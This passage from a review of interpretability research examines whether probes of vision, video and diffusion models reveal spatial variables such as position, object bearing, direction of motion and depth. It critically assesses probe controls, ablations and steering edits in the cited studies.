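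Training may still contribute something. The formula also holds for a trained network, but training can change which pictures have similar activations. That can affect how accurate a probe is, how it computes its answer and how well it works elsewhere.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares how well trained and untrained vision networks predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The untrained networks had much structure in common with one another, but their predictions had an average correlation of 0.162 with measured activity, compared with 0.355 for the trained networks.

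The gain from training can also depend on the architecture and the probe. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), a study of particle detector data, classifiers on untrained encoders already did much better than a naive baseline. Training helped a ResNet more than a PointNet, a network for sets of points. For one of the two experiments, a nonlinear probe did clearly better than a linear one, especially after training, so a linear probe alone would have understated the gain.

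Probes can be equally accurate on two representations that encode the information in different formats. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe on ELMo's second layer was about as accurate at part-of-speech tagging as a probe on a random representation, but had much higher selectivity. The probe on the random representation evidently got more of its accuracy from memorising words.

Training may change something that a probe doesn't measure, even when the trained and untrained networks score nearly the same. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested probes on a network that designs molecules. The probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 for the trained network and 0.581 for an untrained copy, and the scores for every other property differed by at most 0.036. Yet only the trained network could design good molecules that chemists could make. The paper concludes that such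 probes are insensitive to what training accomplished, which seems more plausible than training having accomplished nothing.

The most informative comparison for the virtual room would be to fit the probe for distance to the nearest wall in one room and test it in another with different furniture and lighting. The two coordinates can't transfer because each room has its own origin, but distance to the nearest wall means the same in every room. If the probe still worked on the trained network and failed on the untrained one, that would be evidence that training had produced a code for distance that doesn't depend on how a particular room looks. Luo and colleagues planned to vary the environment in a revision and predicted that their findings would generalise.

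### Units that resemble spatial cells

Luo and colleagues also classified individual units by criteria from neuroscience. They counted a unit as place-like if at least one of the patches of floor where it was active covered no more than half the enclosure. For head direction, they represented the unit's average activity at each of the 24 headings as the length of an arrow pointing in that direction, then measured the length of the average arrow. For borders, they compared activity near each wall with activity further away.

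Many units at every depth of VGG-16 met these criteria. Most met more than one, and the combination of place and direction was common, as it is in the hippocampus. Untrained networks also contained such units. The number of these units in a layer was not clearly related to how well position could be decoded from that layer.

To test whether the readout depended on these units, the researchers ranked them by how strongly they met each criterion, removed the highest-ranking ones and refitted the probe on the rest. The error hardly changed even when they removed a large share, and removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest regression weights raised the error more, but position could still be decoded. Luo and colleagues conclude that spatial cell types are an inevitable product of complex networks and unnecessary for spatial cognition.

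The experiment shows that position information is spread over many units, so decoding it requires no special class of them. It can't show what a navigating animal or network would lose without those units, because removing a unit here meant deleting a column from the probe's data while the network itself ran unchanged. A reviewer made this point in a report that eLife published with the paper, and asked for a network that performs a navigation task with and without its tuned units. Mannes and colleagues ran a test closer to this on vision transformers, scrambling position features inside the network and measuring the loss of classification accuracy.

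The reviewers also doubted that the units resemble the brain's cells closely enough. The walls of the enclosure have distinctive oriented patterns, so even an ordinary edge filter could end up responding only at certain places and headings. The border-like units seem to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, whereas many border cells in animals fire whichever way the animal faces. Place cells and head-direction cells also keep working in the dark, when a purely visual network has no input to tell places apart.

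In their reply, Luo and colleagues defend the networks as a null hypothesis, not as a model of the brain. They argue that anyone who claims a special role for a cell type should first show that it does more than such a network would by default. That demand is fair, and it applies to artificial networks as well. But as one reviewer noted, a null model isn't enough to dismiss the brain data without a quantitative comparison between the two. The editors called the findings important and the evidence incomplete. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* pursues a related idea for the brain itself, on the grounds that dedicated, learned connections can't easily explain many observations about place cells.

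### The bearing of an object that has left the view

A probe in the virtual room needs only the current picture, but Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a readout that should require memory in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*. They used clips of 8, 12, 16 or 24 frames from a camera moving through real rooms, in which an object is visible early and out of view by the end. The probe had to predict the object's bearing, which is its direction relative to the camera in the final frame.

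If the object is at $X$ in the room, the camera is at $t$, and $R$ rotates the room's axes into the camera's, then

$$p = R\,(X - t), \qquad \text{bearing} = \operatorname{atan2}(p_{\text{right}},\, p_{\text{forward}}).$$

When the camera turns 90° to the left, an object that was 20° to the right ends up 110° to the right. When the camera moves sideways, the object's new bearing also depends on its distance. If the camera moves 2 metres to the right, an object that was 2 metres straight ahead ends up 45° to the left, and one that was 4 metres straight ahead ends up 27° to the left.

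The probe received the encoder's features for the whole clip and an object query, the average of the features at the object in the frames that showed it. It didn't receive the object's location or the camera's movements. Yin and colleagues fitted the probes on some scenes and tested them on others. The table gives the average bearing error for the ten frozen encoders and a score for how well a separate probe read the camera's pose (its position and orientation). The pose score is the area under the accuracy curve for errors up to 30°, so 1 would be perfect.

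| Encoder | Type | Bearing error | Pose score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 32.8° | 0.387 |
| VideoMAE | Video encoder | 36.5° | 0.203 |
| V-JEPA2 | Video encoder | 45.3° | 0.185 |
| MiniMax-H3 | Video generator | 56.0° | 0.048 |
| Aether | World model | 61.2° | 0.019 |
| Wan | Video generator | 62.4° | 0.065 |
| DINOv2 | Image encoder | 65.4° | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Vision-language model | 68.6° | 0.027 |
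| LingBot-video | Video generator | 70.3° | 0.023 |
| CogVideoX | Video generator | 70.6° | 0.028 |

If the camera covers 90° and the objects out of view are spread evenly over the remaining 270°, always answering "directly behind" gives an average error of 67.5°. This is a fairer baseline than a random bearing, which would be off by 90° on average, because an object out of view can't be straight ahead. Some of the encoders near the bottom may therefore do little better than a fixed guess.

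Fast3R's lead may be partly due to memorisation, because its training data include ScanNet++, the source of the clips, and some of the test scenes. Splitting the scenes between fitting and testing keeps the probe from memorising them, but the encoder may already have done so. The 95% intervals for Fast3R (29.8° to 36.0°) and VideoMAE (33.4° to 39.7°) also overlap.

The ranking also depends on which layer is read and how many frames the encoder has seen. At an earlier layer and with 8 frames, V-JEPA2 had an error of 28.8°, slightly better than VideoMAE's best result. With 24 frames instead of 8, the error rose for all eight encoders in that comparison, and VideoMAE's went from 29.6° to 54.8°. This doesn't show that the extra frames caused the increase, because a longer clip also ends at a different place.

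Encoders with good readouts of the visible scene didn't always give a good bearing. DINOv2 was far better than VideoMAE at depth, at telling objects apart and at matching points between views, but its bearing error was almost 30° larger. DINOv2 has no mechanism for relating frames, so the probe had to do this entirely by itself. Across the ten encoders, the bearing readout had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the pose readout and at most 0.43 with the other three measures.

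Yin and colleagues infer that the bearing readout builds on camera pose. This is geometrically plausible, since a 30° error in the camera's turn produces a 30° error in the bearing. The correlation is weaker support than it looks, because it comes largely from the top three encoders and is only 0.29 among the other seven. The encoders also differ in architecture, training data and objective, any of which could improve both readouts independently. None of the ten is untrained, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of VideoMAE's 36.5° is due to training.

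### Which inputs the readout depends on

A low error shows that the bearing can be decoded from the features and the object query together, but not that the probe gets it from the earlier views. To test this, Yin and colleagues kept the fitted probe and the object query fixed and changed the clip's features. The table shows how many degrees the error rose in 12-frame clips. An asterisk marks a 95% interval that excludes zero.

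| Encoder | Final frame only | Frames showing the object removed | All frames removed | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA2 | 10.3* | 9.2* | 9.7* | 0.0 | 2.2* |
| Wan | 10.0* | 6.6* | 13.6* | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| VideoMAE | 2.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| CogVideoX | −3.4 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The readouts from V-JEPA2 and Wan clearly depend on the earlier frames. For V-JEPA2, keeping only the final frame was no better than removing every frame, so nearly all the measurable benefit came from the earlier frames. Wan's probe uses the video even though its overall error is close to that of a fixed guess. CogVideoX's probe apparently doesn't use the video at all.

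Surprisingly, removing all the frames had no reliable effect on VideoMAE, which had the second-lowest error in the main comparison. The interval for the change in error runs from −2.4° to 14.6°, so a moderate dependence on the frames is possible. If VideoMAE does not depend on them, its accuracy must come from the object query. Patch features carry position as well as appearance, so the query may indicate, for example, that the object was last near the left edge of the picture, in which case it is probably still to the left. VideoMAE also processes the frames of a clip together, so if the query came from that joint processing, it could already contain information about how the camera moved later.

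The second possibility matters because Yin and colleagues changed the features after the encoder had processed the clip. Removing an early frame's features doesn't remove what that frame contributed to the features of other frames. A stricter control would delete frames from the video before encoding it and take the query from a separate picture of the object. Refitting the probe after each deletion would also help, because a probe fitted only on complete input may do badly on incomplete input for that reason alone.

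The shuffling and reversal tests moved only the contents of the earlier frames, leaving the final frame and the time labels in place. Shuffling changed the error by less than 1° for every encoder, so the probes show no sign of tracking the camera step by step. An object can be located without such tracking. If an early frame shows both the object and a window, and the final frame shows the same window, matching the two views can be enough, regardless of the order of the earlier frames.

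### Whether a readout helps to choose an action

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues fitted a probe to predict the features of a later frame from a clip and the camera's next movement. With V-JEPA2, the prediction depended on the movement. Giving the probe the correct movement instead of a wrong one raised its success at picking the right frame from eight candidates by 18.8 percentage points. But the prediction was of no practical use, because when the candidates came from the whole test set, it found the right frame only 13.0% of the time, while copying the features of the last frame found it 19.9% of the time.

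The researchers tested actions with four encoders: DINOv2, Fast3R, V-JEPA2 and Wan. A probe received the features of an 8-frame clip and of a goal picture. In one version, it had to choose which of two camera movements would bring the camera closer to the goal's pose, and it was right in 76% to 80% of cases. A probe given only the two movements reached 68%, so most of the success above the 50% chance level required neither the clip nor the goal. When the full probe was given the wrong goals, its accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, so its choice depends on the goal and the correct goal helps.

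In the other version, the probe had to produce a movement. Replacing the goal with one from another scene turned the predicted direction by 30° to 46° on average, so the output depends on the goal. But the predicted movement brought the camera closer to the true goal in only 50% to 60% of cases, and about as often with the wrong goal as with the right one. The two rates differed by −2.3 to +1.2 percentage points, and every interval included zero. With all four encoders, a probe that received no goal did slightly better than the full probe, although the difference was statistically clear only for V-JEPA2.

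The failure may come from the probe or its training data. The predicted directions were 65° to 70° away from the recorded ones on average, and an error that large could easily hide a turn of 30° to 46° in response to the goal. The probe was trained on only 1,024 recorded trajectories, with the view four steps later as the goal. Someone filming a room may turn away from that view before turning towards it, so copying the first recorded movement doesn't necessarily teach the probe to approach the goal. The probe that chose between two movements was trained directly on which one made more progress, which may be why the goal helped there.

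Fast3R did best in both versions, as it had on bearing and pose. This is little evidence on whether a better bearing readout leads to better actions, because only four encoders were compared and Fast3R may have been familiar with the scenes. The encoders also played no part in choosing the movements. Showing that a system meets Harding's condition, that it uses the information, would require a network that moves towards goals on its own. The experimenter would change the network's internal bearing of a hidden object and check whether it turns by a matching amount.

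## Direction of motion in video encoders

A single frame can show where a ball is but not which way it is rolling, so a network has to compare frames to find the direction of motion. A good readout of direction could therefore be evidence that the network computes something no single frame contains. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a readout in two families of video transformers. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the activations of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2 learns by reconstructing their pixels. A patch in V-JEPA 2 is a 16-pixel square that spans two consecutive frames, so even the first layer receives some information about change.

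### Speed before direction

Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling across a floor in a straight line at constant speed, seen from above. They used eight directions, 45° apart, and seven speeds, from 1 to 7 metres per second. For each combination of direction and speed, they drew seven starting positions at random from a square 4 metres wide. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts two thirds of a second.

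Linear probes were fitted at every layer to activations averaged over all patches and frames, with sine and cosine as the targets for direction. Speed was readable from the earliest layers. Direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through, around layer 8 of 24 in the Large version of V-JEPA 2. Readings of the two velocity components, which combine speed and direction, also improved at that depth.

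At the same depth, other probes began to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. Their accuracy rose from about 50% to between 85% and 95%. Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. Probes for detecting shuffled frames also improved there, but probes for counting objects or classifying photographs showed no similar jump.

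Speed may be easier to read out than direction because a faster ball changes more of the picture from one frame to the next, whichever way it moves. A probe can therefore estimate speed from the total amount of change. Direction also depends on where the change happens, and averaging over the patches discards that information.

The late rise is more informative than a high score in one layer would be, because the early layers show how much a linear probe can read from the same clips after little processing. An untrained network's scores might also rise with depth, however, so the early layers don't replace an untrained network as a control.

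Joseph and colleagues also conclude that the encoders extract acceleration without first computing velocity, because both are readable at the same stage. But their 280 acceleration clips can't distinguish the two quantities. In each clip, the ball starts from rest and speeds up at a constant rate $a$, so its average speed over a time $T$ is always $aT/2$. A probe that reads average velocity can therefore give the acceleration by rescaling its output.

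### What position gives away

An object's position can reveal its direction of motion without any comparison of frames. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) fitted linear probes to tell left-to-right motion from right-to-left motion, using real clips of people handling objects and mirror images of those clips. Accuracy was 98.8% for V-JEPA 2.1 and 97.4% for SigLIP, even though SigLIP encodes each frame separately. They report that position in the first time step is enough to solve this task with either encoder, presumably because an object about to move right usually starts on the left. The encoders differed more on the harder task of telling whether a clip was running forwards or backwards, where accuracy was 80.8% for V-JEPA 2.1 and 65.3% for SigLIP.

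In the rolling-ball clips, the random starting positions largely remove this clue from the first frame, but later frames still contain it. At 7 metres per second, the ball travels 4.4 metres between the first frame and the last, which is more than the width of the square it starts in. Suppose a linear readout knows only the ball's final position. If the ball stays in view, its $R^2$ for the sine and cosine of the direction is

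$$R^2 = \frac{(\bar v\,T/2)^2}{\tfrac12\left(\sigma_0^2 + \overline{v^2}\,T^2/2\right)} \approx 0.60,$$

where $\bar v = 4$ is the mean speed, $\overline{v^2} = 20$ the mean squared speed, $T = 0.625$ seconds the time between the first and last frames, and $\sigma_0^2 = 4/3$ the variance of the starting position along one axis. Knowing only the average position over the clip gives about 0.34.

The late rise in the probe's score doesn't rule out this shortcut. V-JEPA 2 uses rotary position embeddings, so it may need several layers to build up absolute position, as the rotary image networks of Mannes and colleagues did. Part of the rise at layer 8 could therefore come from the ball's position becoming readable. But the direction probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.97, far more than position at one moment can explain, so the activations must contain some information about how the position changes.

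A stricter test would pair the same positions with opposite directions of motion. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) describes pairs of scenes with the same arrangement of objects and opposite velocities, and velocity probes that receive one frame, two frames or a longer window. For the rolling ball, one could play each clip backwards. The ball would pass through the same positions, and the readout should change by 180°.

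### Other patches, objects and appearances

Joseph and colleagues also fitted probes to individual patches. In the early layers, information about direction was too scattered to read reliably from any single patch. Between layers 7 and 8, direction became readable from single patches across the frame, and probes fitted on patches in one half of the frame began to work in the other half.

Patches in different places therefore come to encode direction in the same way. This doesn't show that the encoder treats a ball on the left like a ball on the right, because by this depth patches far from the ball also carry information about its motion. One could test that by fitting the probe on clips where the ball stays in the left half and evaluating it on clips where the ball stays in the right half.

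The results were much weaker with several objects. On CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos in which objects move and collide, Joseph and colleagues fitted a separate velocity probe for each of 48 kinds of object. The scores rose at the same depth as before, but when averaged by shape or material, $R^2$ reached only about 0.2 at best. The best individual objects reached about 0.35. An $R^2$ of 0.2 means the typical error is 11% smaller than from always guessing the mean.

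Averaging over the patches may be partly responsible, since it mixes the motions of all the objects and the probe must then pick out one. Still, the near-perfect readout applies to scenes with only one moving object. To follow several objects, a network also has to keep track of which motion belongs to which object, and these probes give little evidence that the networks do this.

All 392 clips also show the same kind of ball in the same scene. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) tested whether direction can still be read out when appearance changes drastically. They fitted decoders to natural videos, then tested them on videos of random pixels that moved as the original objects had. Accuracy fell to chance for video networks, but decoders fitted to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques still worked.

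The networks may still compute motion in the random-pixel videos but represent it differently. Refitting the decoder on those videos would test this. Dunnhofer and colleagues tested different networks from Joseph and colleagues, but their result is a reason not to expect a probe fitted to one rolling ball to work for motion in general.

### A ring of preferred directions

To see how the network encodes direction, Joseph and colleagues modelled the response $y$ of each unit in V-JEPA 2 as

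$$y = b_0 + b_1\cos\theta + b_2\sin\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of motion. The unit's preferred direction is $\operatorname{atan2}(b_2, b_1)$, and $\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}$ gives the strength of its tuning. A unit with $b_1 = b_2 = 0.3$, for example, prefers 45° and responds least at 225°.

In layer 0, tuning to direction was sporadic and disorganised. By layer 8, most units were strongly tuned to direction, and their preferred directions formed a ring covering the whole circle. There was no such ring for speed. Joseph and colleagues compare the ring to the population codes for motion in the brain.

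If every unit followed the formula exactly, the activity of thousands of units would depend on just two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, so the ring alone doesn't imply a code with many dimensions. Units with random values of $b_1$ and $b_2$ would also cover the circle. Only narrower tuning curves, like those of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, would require more dimensions.

### Removing one probe after another

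Joseph and colleagues found that changing activations only within the plane of the ring had little effect on the decoded direction. They suspected that the code had more dimensions and tried to count them by repeatedly removing what a probe uses:

1. Fit a linear probe with weights $W_k$ to predict $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$ from the current activations $X^{(k)}$.
2. Compute perpendicular unit vectors $Q_k$ that span the two directions in activation space that the probe uses.
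3. Remove those directions from every activation: $X^{(k+1)} = X^{(k)} - X^{(k)}Q_kQ_k^\top$.
4. Fit a new probe to what is left, and stop when its score approaches chance.

After $K$ probes, the procedure has removed $2K$ dimensions. The main text reports roughly 40 to 50 features for direction in the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output, compared with about 20 for distinguishing possible from impossible videos.

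The scores of successive direction probes alternated between higher and lower values, but those of speed probes did not. Joseph and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction features come in sine-cosine pairs. If one step removes the sine feature of a pair, the next probe can read only the cosine well, so its score drops. Once the cosine feature is also removed, the following probe uses an intact pair and the score recovers.

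That explanation would fit a procedure that removed one dimension at a time. Here, each probe predicts sine and cosine together, and each step removes both of the probe's directions, so a clean pair should disappear in one step. The alternation may still come from some kind of paired structure, but it doesn't show which directions form the pairs.

The counts also depend on when the procedure stops and how much data it uses. In one of the paper's figures, the procedure stops when $R^2$ falls below 0.3, but the description of the method uses 0.1. A table gives 136 dimensions for layer 8, but in the steering experiment, 25 probes (50 dimensions) fitted on 240 clips were enough to reach the 0.1 threshold. The table lists exactly 400 dimensions for each of the last four layers, which looks like a preset maximum. If each clip contributes one averaged activation, 392 clips can't differ along 400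 independent directions.

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, found a very different number of removals with the same kind of procedure. In the smaller VideoMAE-base, accuracy at telling possible from impossible videos fell to nearly chance after two or three removals. The first probe was only 70.1% accurate, so a relatively small drop was enough to bring it near chance.

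Even with unlimited data, the procedure can count more dimensions than the signal occupies. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ is noise. The best probe computes $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so the procedure removes the direction $(1, -1)$. The remainder is proportional to $x_1 + x_2 = s + 2n$. A second probe can still read the signal from that sum, though less accurately, so the count rises to two. Removing $x_1$ instead would have left only noise, and the count would have stayed at one.

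For direction of motion, too, removing the two directions in activation space along which the activations covary with sine and cosine is enough to make both unreadable by any linear probe on a given dataset. A count of 50 or 136 is the number of successive probes that can find some trace of the signal, not the smallest number of dimensions that hold the direction of motion. Such redundancy in the signal may matter for how robust the code is.

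### Blocking nearby attention

In another experiment, Joseph and colleagues changed the network's computation instead of its finished activations. They blocked attention to patches that were close in space, close in time or both in the layers of the emergence zone. The table shows the effect on probes for direction, possible versus impossible videos, and ImageNet photographs. A time step covers two frames.

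| Blocked attention | Direction $R^2$ | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and within 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Direction could still be read out under either kind of blocking alone, but hardly at all when the two were combined. The combination barely affected the classification of photographs, so it didn't simply break the network. The amount of blocking can't explain the result either, because direction still had an $R^2$ of 0.83 when three time steps were blocked, which cuts off up to seven of the eight steps for a patch. The encoder evidently builds its readable code for direction by comparing nearby patches, and it is enough for the patches to be near each other in either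 space or time.

Joseph and colleagues conclude that the same local attention supports both direction and the judgement of possible and impossible videos, but the table suggests that the two depend on it in different ways. Blocking three time steps reduced the possible-or-impossible probe to near chance but left direction mostly readable. The combined blocking did far more damage to direction.

They also found that the directions removed for the two variables overlap no more than random subspaces of the same size would, and inferred that the network doesn't reuse its code for motion direction to judge plausibility. That may be right, but the example with $s$ and $n$ shows that a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the signal they read. Little overlap between two sets of probe weights is therefore weak evidence that the underlying signals are separate.

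### Steering towards 90°

Joseph and colleagues then tried to set the direction to a chosen value at layer 8. They fitted a sequence of 25 probes on 240 clips and combined their weights into a basis $V$. For a clip with activation $x$, the edit keeps everything outside this subspace and replaces what lies inside it:

$$x^* = Vc^* + (x - VV^\top x).$$

They chose the coordinates $c^*$ by least squares so that every probe would output the target angle. A separate probe, fitted on the other 103 clips, then read the direction from the edited activations of those clips.

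The target was always 90°. Before the edit, the separate probe's readings were on average 82.9° from the target, roughly as expected for clips spread over all eight directions. The error stayed above 50° with one to five probes in the edit and fell to 11.9° with 20.

The main text reports a much smaller error, below 0.5° when the edit uses all the probes, compared with more than 80° when it uses a single probe. The smaller error was probably measured with the same probes used for steering. Twenty-five probes have 50 outputs, and the edit can adjust 50 coordinates, so it can generally make all of them read exactly 90°, whatever the activations represent. The 11.9° error is the better measure of success because the edit wasn't designed around the probe that produced it.

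That probe had 1,024 weights for each output but was fitted on only 103 clips, and it was later applied to those same clips. Its $R^2$ of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would read direction in new clips. But an edit derived from entirely different clips still brought its readings 71° closer to the target, so the two sets of probes must rely partly on the same signal.

Joseph and colleagues also report that the readings moved away from the true directions as they approached the target, and regard this as confirmation that the edit shifts the representation. But moving toward the target automatically means moving away from the true direction, since a single reading can't be close to two different angles.

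The experiment also doesn't establish that steering needs dozens of dimensions. Let $\mu_\theta$ be the average activation for clips with direction $\theta$. An accurate linear probe gives roughly the right sine and cosine for each clip, so it also does for the average. Adding $\mu_{90°} - \mu_\theta$ to a clip's activation should then move the reading to about 90°. With eight directions, all such shifts fit into at most seven dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues changed a language model's character count by replacing averages in a similar way. The experiment seems to have needed about 20 probes because it edited along probe weights, which can differ greatly between equally accurate probes.

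The test also does not show that the code is continuous. The clips contain only eight angles, and the target was one of them. Eight separate clusters arranged in a ring could produce the same probe scores and steering result. Testing the readout on clips at angles left out of the fitting, such as 70° or 100°, would show whether it gives sensible values between the eight angles. Steering to those angles would show whether the edit also works there.

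### A probe as the judge

The larger limitation is that a probe at layer 8 judged an edit made at layer 8, so the test did not involve the rest of the network. Such a result can mean little when the probe also supplies the direction of the edit, as in Alam's experiment. At layer 5, Alam added a multiple of the possible-or-impossible probe's weight vector $w$ to the activations. A step of length 5 raised the probe's probability of "impossible" to 1.0, and a step in the opposite direction lowered it to about 0. But adding $\alpha w/\lVert w\rVert$ to an activation changes the probe's score by exactly $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$, so a large enough step would have the same effect on a probe fitted to random labels.

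Alam also found that the edit had no effect when made in layers 6 to 11, and concluded that the relevant representation is localised in the earlier layers. But the probe read layer 5, which changes in later layers can't affect.

Joseph and colleagues avoided the first problem by using a separate probe, but their test still can't show that the encoder uses the direction. V-JEPA 2 has a predictor that forecasts the activations of hidden or future patches, so one could check whether the forecast ball changes course after the edit. A good readout doesn't guarantee that it would. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) reports exploratory work with models of fluid flow, in which a direction in activation space gave an almost perfect readout of how the flow's energy is divided between large and small scales. Moving the activations along that direction left the decoded flow unchanged.

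A model can also compute the direction of motion without using it. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-Video, a model that answers questions about videos, on clips of a single shape moving left, right, up or down. They randomised the start and end positions to make position a weaker clue to direction, although a shape that moves right and stays in the frame must still start with some room on its right. A probe read the direction from the encoder's output with 99.8% accuracy, but it received the features of all the frames and could have compared positions itself. Direction was also readable from the single vector at the position where the model produces its answer, with an average accuracy of 95.3% across layers. The model's answers were right only 27.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

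## Depth in image models and edits that change the output

An image generator allows a better test of whether a network uses a spatial variable, because its output is a picture of a scene. A researcher can change a value inside the network, let the network finish the picture, and measure the scene in the result. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind on Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text prompts. The experiment looked for depth, the distance from the viewer to each part of the scene, in a version of the model trained without explicit depth information.

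### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that engineers add to images in varying amounts. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise it predicts, and repeats. Chen and colleagues used 15 of these steps. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a small grid of numbers instead of from pixels. A second network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses images into this grid and turns the finished grid back into a picture. With the sampler used here, the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the image, so researchers can rerun a generation and change only one thing.

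### Reading the scene before it is visible

Generated scenes have no true depth to measure, so Chen and colleagues took their labels from two other networks. MiDaS estimates relative depth at each pixel, and TRACER outlines the salient object, the one that stands out from the background. The team generated 1,000 images from different prompts. They discarded distorted or explicit images, images without depth (such as black-and-white comics) and images in which TRACER found no object. Of the remaining 617, they used 246 for fitting and 371 for testing.

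They fitted separate linear probes for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps. A probe applies the same weights at every place in the layer's grid, which gives a coarse map that they enlarged to the size of the image. For the salient object, they scored the map with the Dice coefficient,

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

where $A$ is the predicted region and $B$ is TRACER's. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. For depth, they used the root-mean-square error, which has no physical unit here because MiDaS gives only relative values.

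| Network probed | Salient object (Dice) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| VAE, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained copy, step 15 (best) | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The probes' accuracy rose steeply over the first five steps and hardly at all afterwards. At step 5, the picture still looked like noise to a person, but the probes could already predict roughly where things would be and how far away. For one unfinished picture of a hotel room, MiDaS produced no usable depth estimate until step 11. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because MiDaS was trained on clean photographs.

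The untrained copy did far worse than the trained network, unlike in the virtual room of Luo and colleagues. A likely reason is that every test picture here shows a new scene, so resemblance to the pictures used for fitting helps much less. The depth information that can be read from the trained network therefore comes mostly from training.

### Moving the scene from inside

To test whether the network uses this code, Chen and colleagues tried to move the scene without changing the prompt or the starting noise:

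1. They shifted the depth map of an original image by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, about a fifth of the picture's width, and filled the gap by repeating the values at the edge.
2. They generated the image again, but paused the network at a self-attention layer and applied the fitted probe $p$ to the activation $a$.
3. They measured the mismatch $L$ between the probe's reading and the shifted map $d'$, and used the gradient $\partial L(p(a), d')/\partial a$ to adjust the activation until the probe read the shifted scene. The probe's own weights stayed fixed.
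4. They put the edited activation back and let the network continue. They edited every self-attention layer in the first three denoising steps and left the other twelve steps alone.
5. They ran MiDaS on the finished picture and compared its depth map with the shifted one.

They did the same for the salient object with TRACER's outline, editing only the layers in the second half of the network during the first five steps. Five random shifts of each test image gave 1,855 edits for each variable.

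The edit reduced the median error between the shifted depth map and the picture's measured depth from 1.02 to 0.63. If the maps have a standard deviation of about 1, as the untrained network's error of 0.95 suggests, the correlation between the two rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8. For the salient object, the edit raised the median Dice coefficient from 0.46 to 0.69. The unedited score is well above zero because a large object overlaps its own shifted outline.

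This is much stronger evidence than changing a probe's answer, even when a second probe measures the change, as in the steering experiment of Joseph and colleagues. At least ten more denoising steps and the VAE come between the edit and the measurement, which uses only the pixels. If the network didn't use the directions that the probe reads, the object would stay where it was. General damage to the picture is also an unlikely explanation, because it wouldn't move the object to the place that the researchers had picked at random. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the network meets Harding's condition of using the information. The misrepresentation condition is harder to apply to a generator, because there is no scene outside the picture that the network could misrepresent.

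The evaluation is not fully independent, though, because MiDaS and TRACER also supplied the labels for the probes. If MiDaS tended to treat blurred regions as distant, the probe would partly learn to detect blur, the edit would move the blur, and MiDaS's depth estimate would change accordingly. Scoring the pictures with a different depth estimator would help rule this out.

The edits may also have pushed activations outside their normal range. In one of the middle layers, the activation has 16 × 16 × 1,280 = 327,680 numbers, but the probe computes only 256 depth values from them, so very many different edits would produce the intended depth values. Most of those edits probably give activations that never occur in ordinary generation. Chen and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which scales the step for each number separately, so features the probe barely uses can change about as much as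 those it relies on. An unnaturally strong signal for "object here" could create an object even if the network normally places objects in some other way.

A safer edit would copy activations from a run in which the object was in the new place, as Tartaglini and colleagues did with the dots in a chart. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) calls for comparing an edit against no edit, a random edit and an edit towards a wrong target. Chen and colleagues report only the comparison with no edit.

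### Edits that come too late

Layout is easiest to decode late in generation, but by then editing it has little effect. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same version of Stable Diffusion and matched the features to objects. They used the features active at the first of 50 steps to predict where each object in the prompt would appear. On average, the area shared by the predicted and actual regions was about 26% of their combined area. The predictions improved until about the middle of the process and then levelled off.

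They then tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. This worked in the early steps but failed in the middle and late ones. In one edit made midway through the process, a teacup in the target area turned into a book, while the large book that should have moved stayed in place. Chen and colleagues also found that late edits couldn't effectively move objects.

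A plausible reason is that the partly denoised image already contains the layout by the middle of the process. The network receives that image at every step, so any change to the internal layout conflicts with the input. Position is still easy to decode at that stage, but the decoded value may largely reflect what is already in the image.

Even the early edits had to be strong. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that skip connections, which carry activations around the edited layer, restore the original layout. Strong edits can overcome this, but they are also more likely to push activations outside their normal range.

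### Removing a depth direction from a classifier

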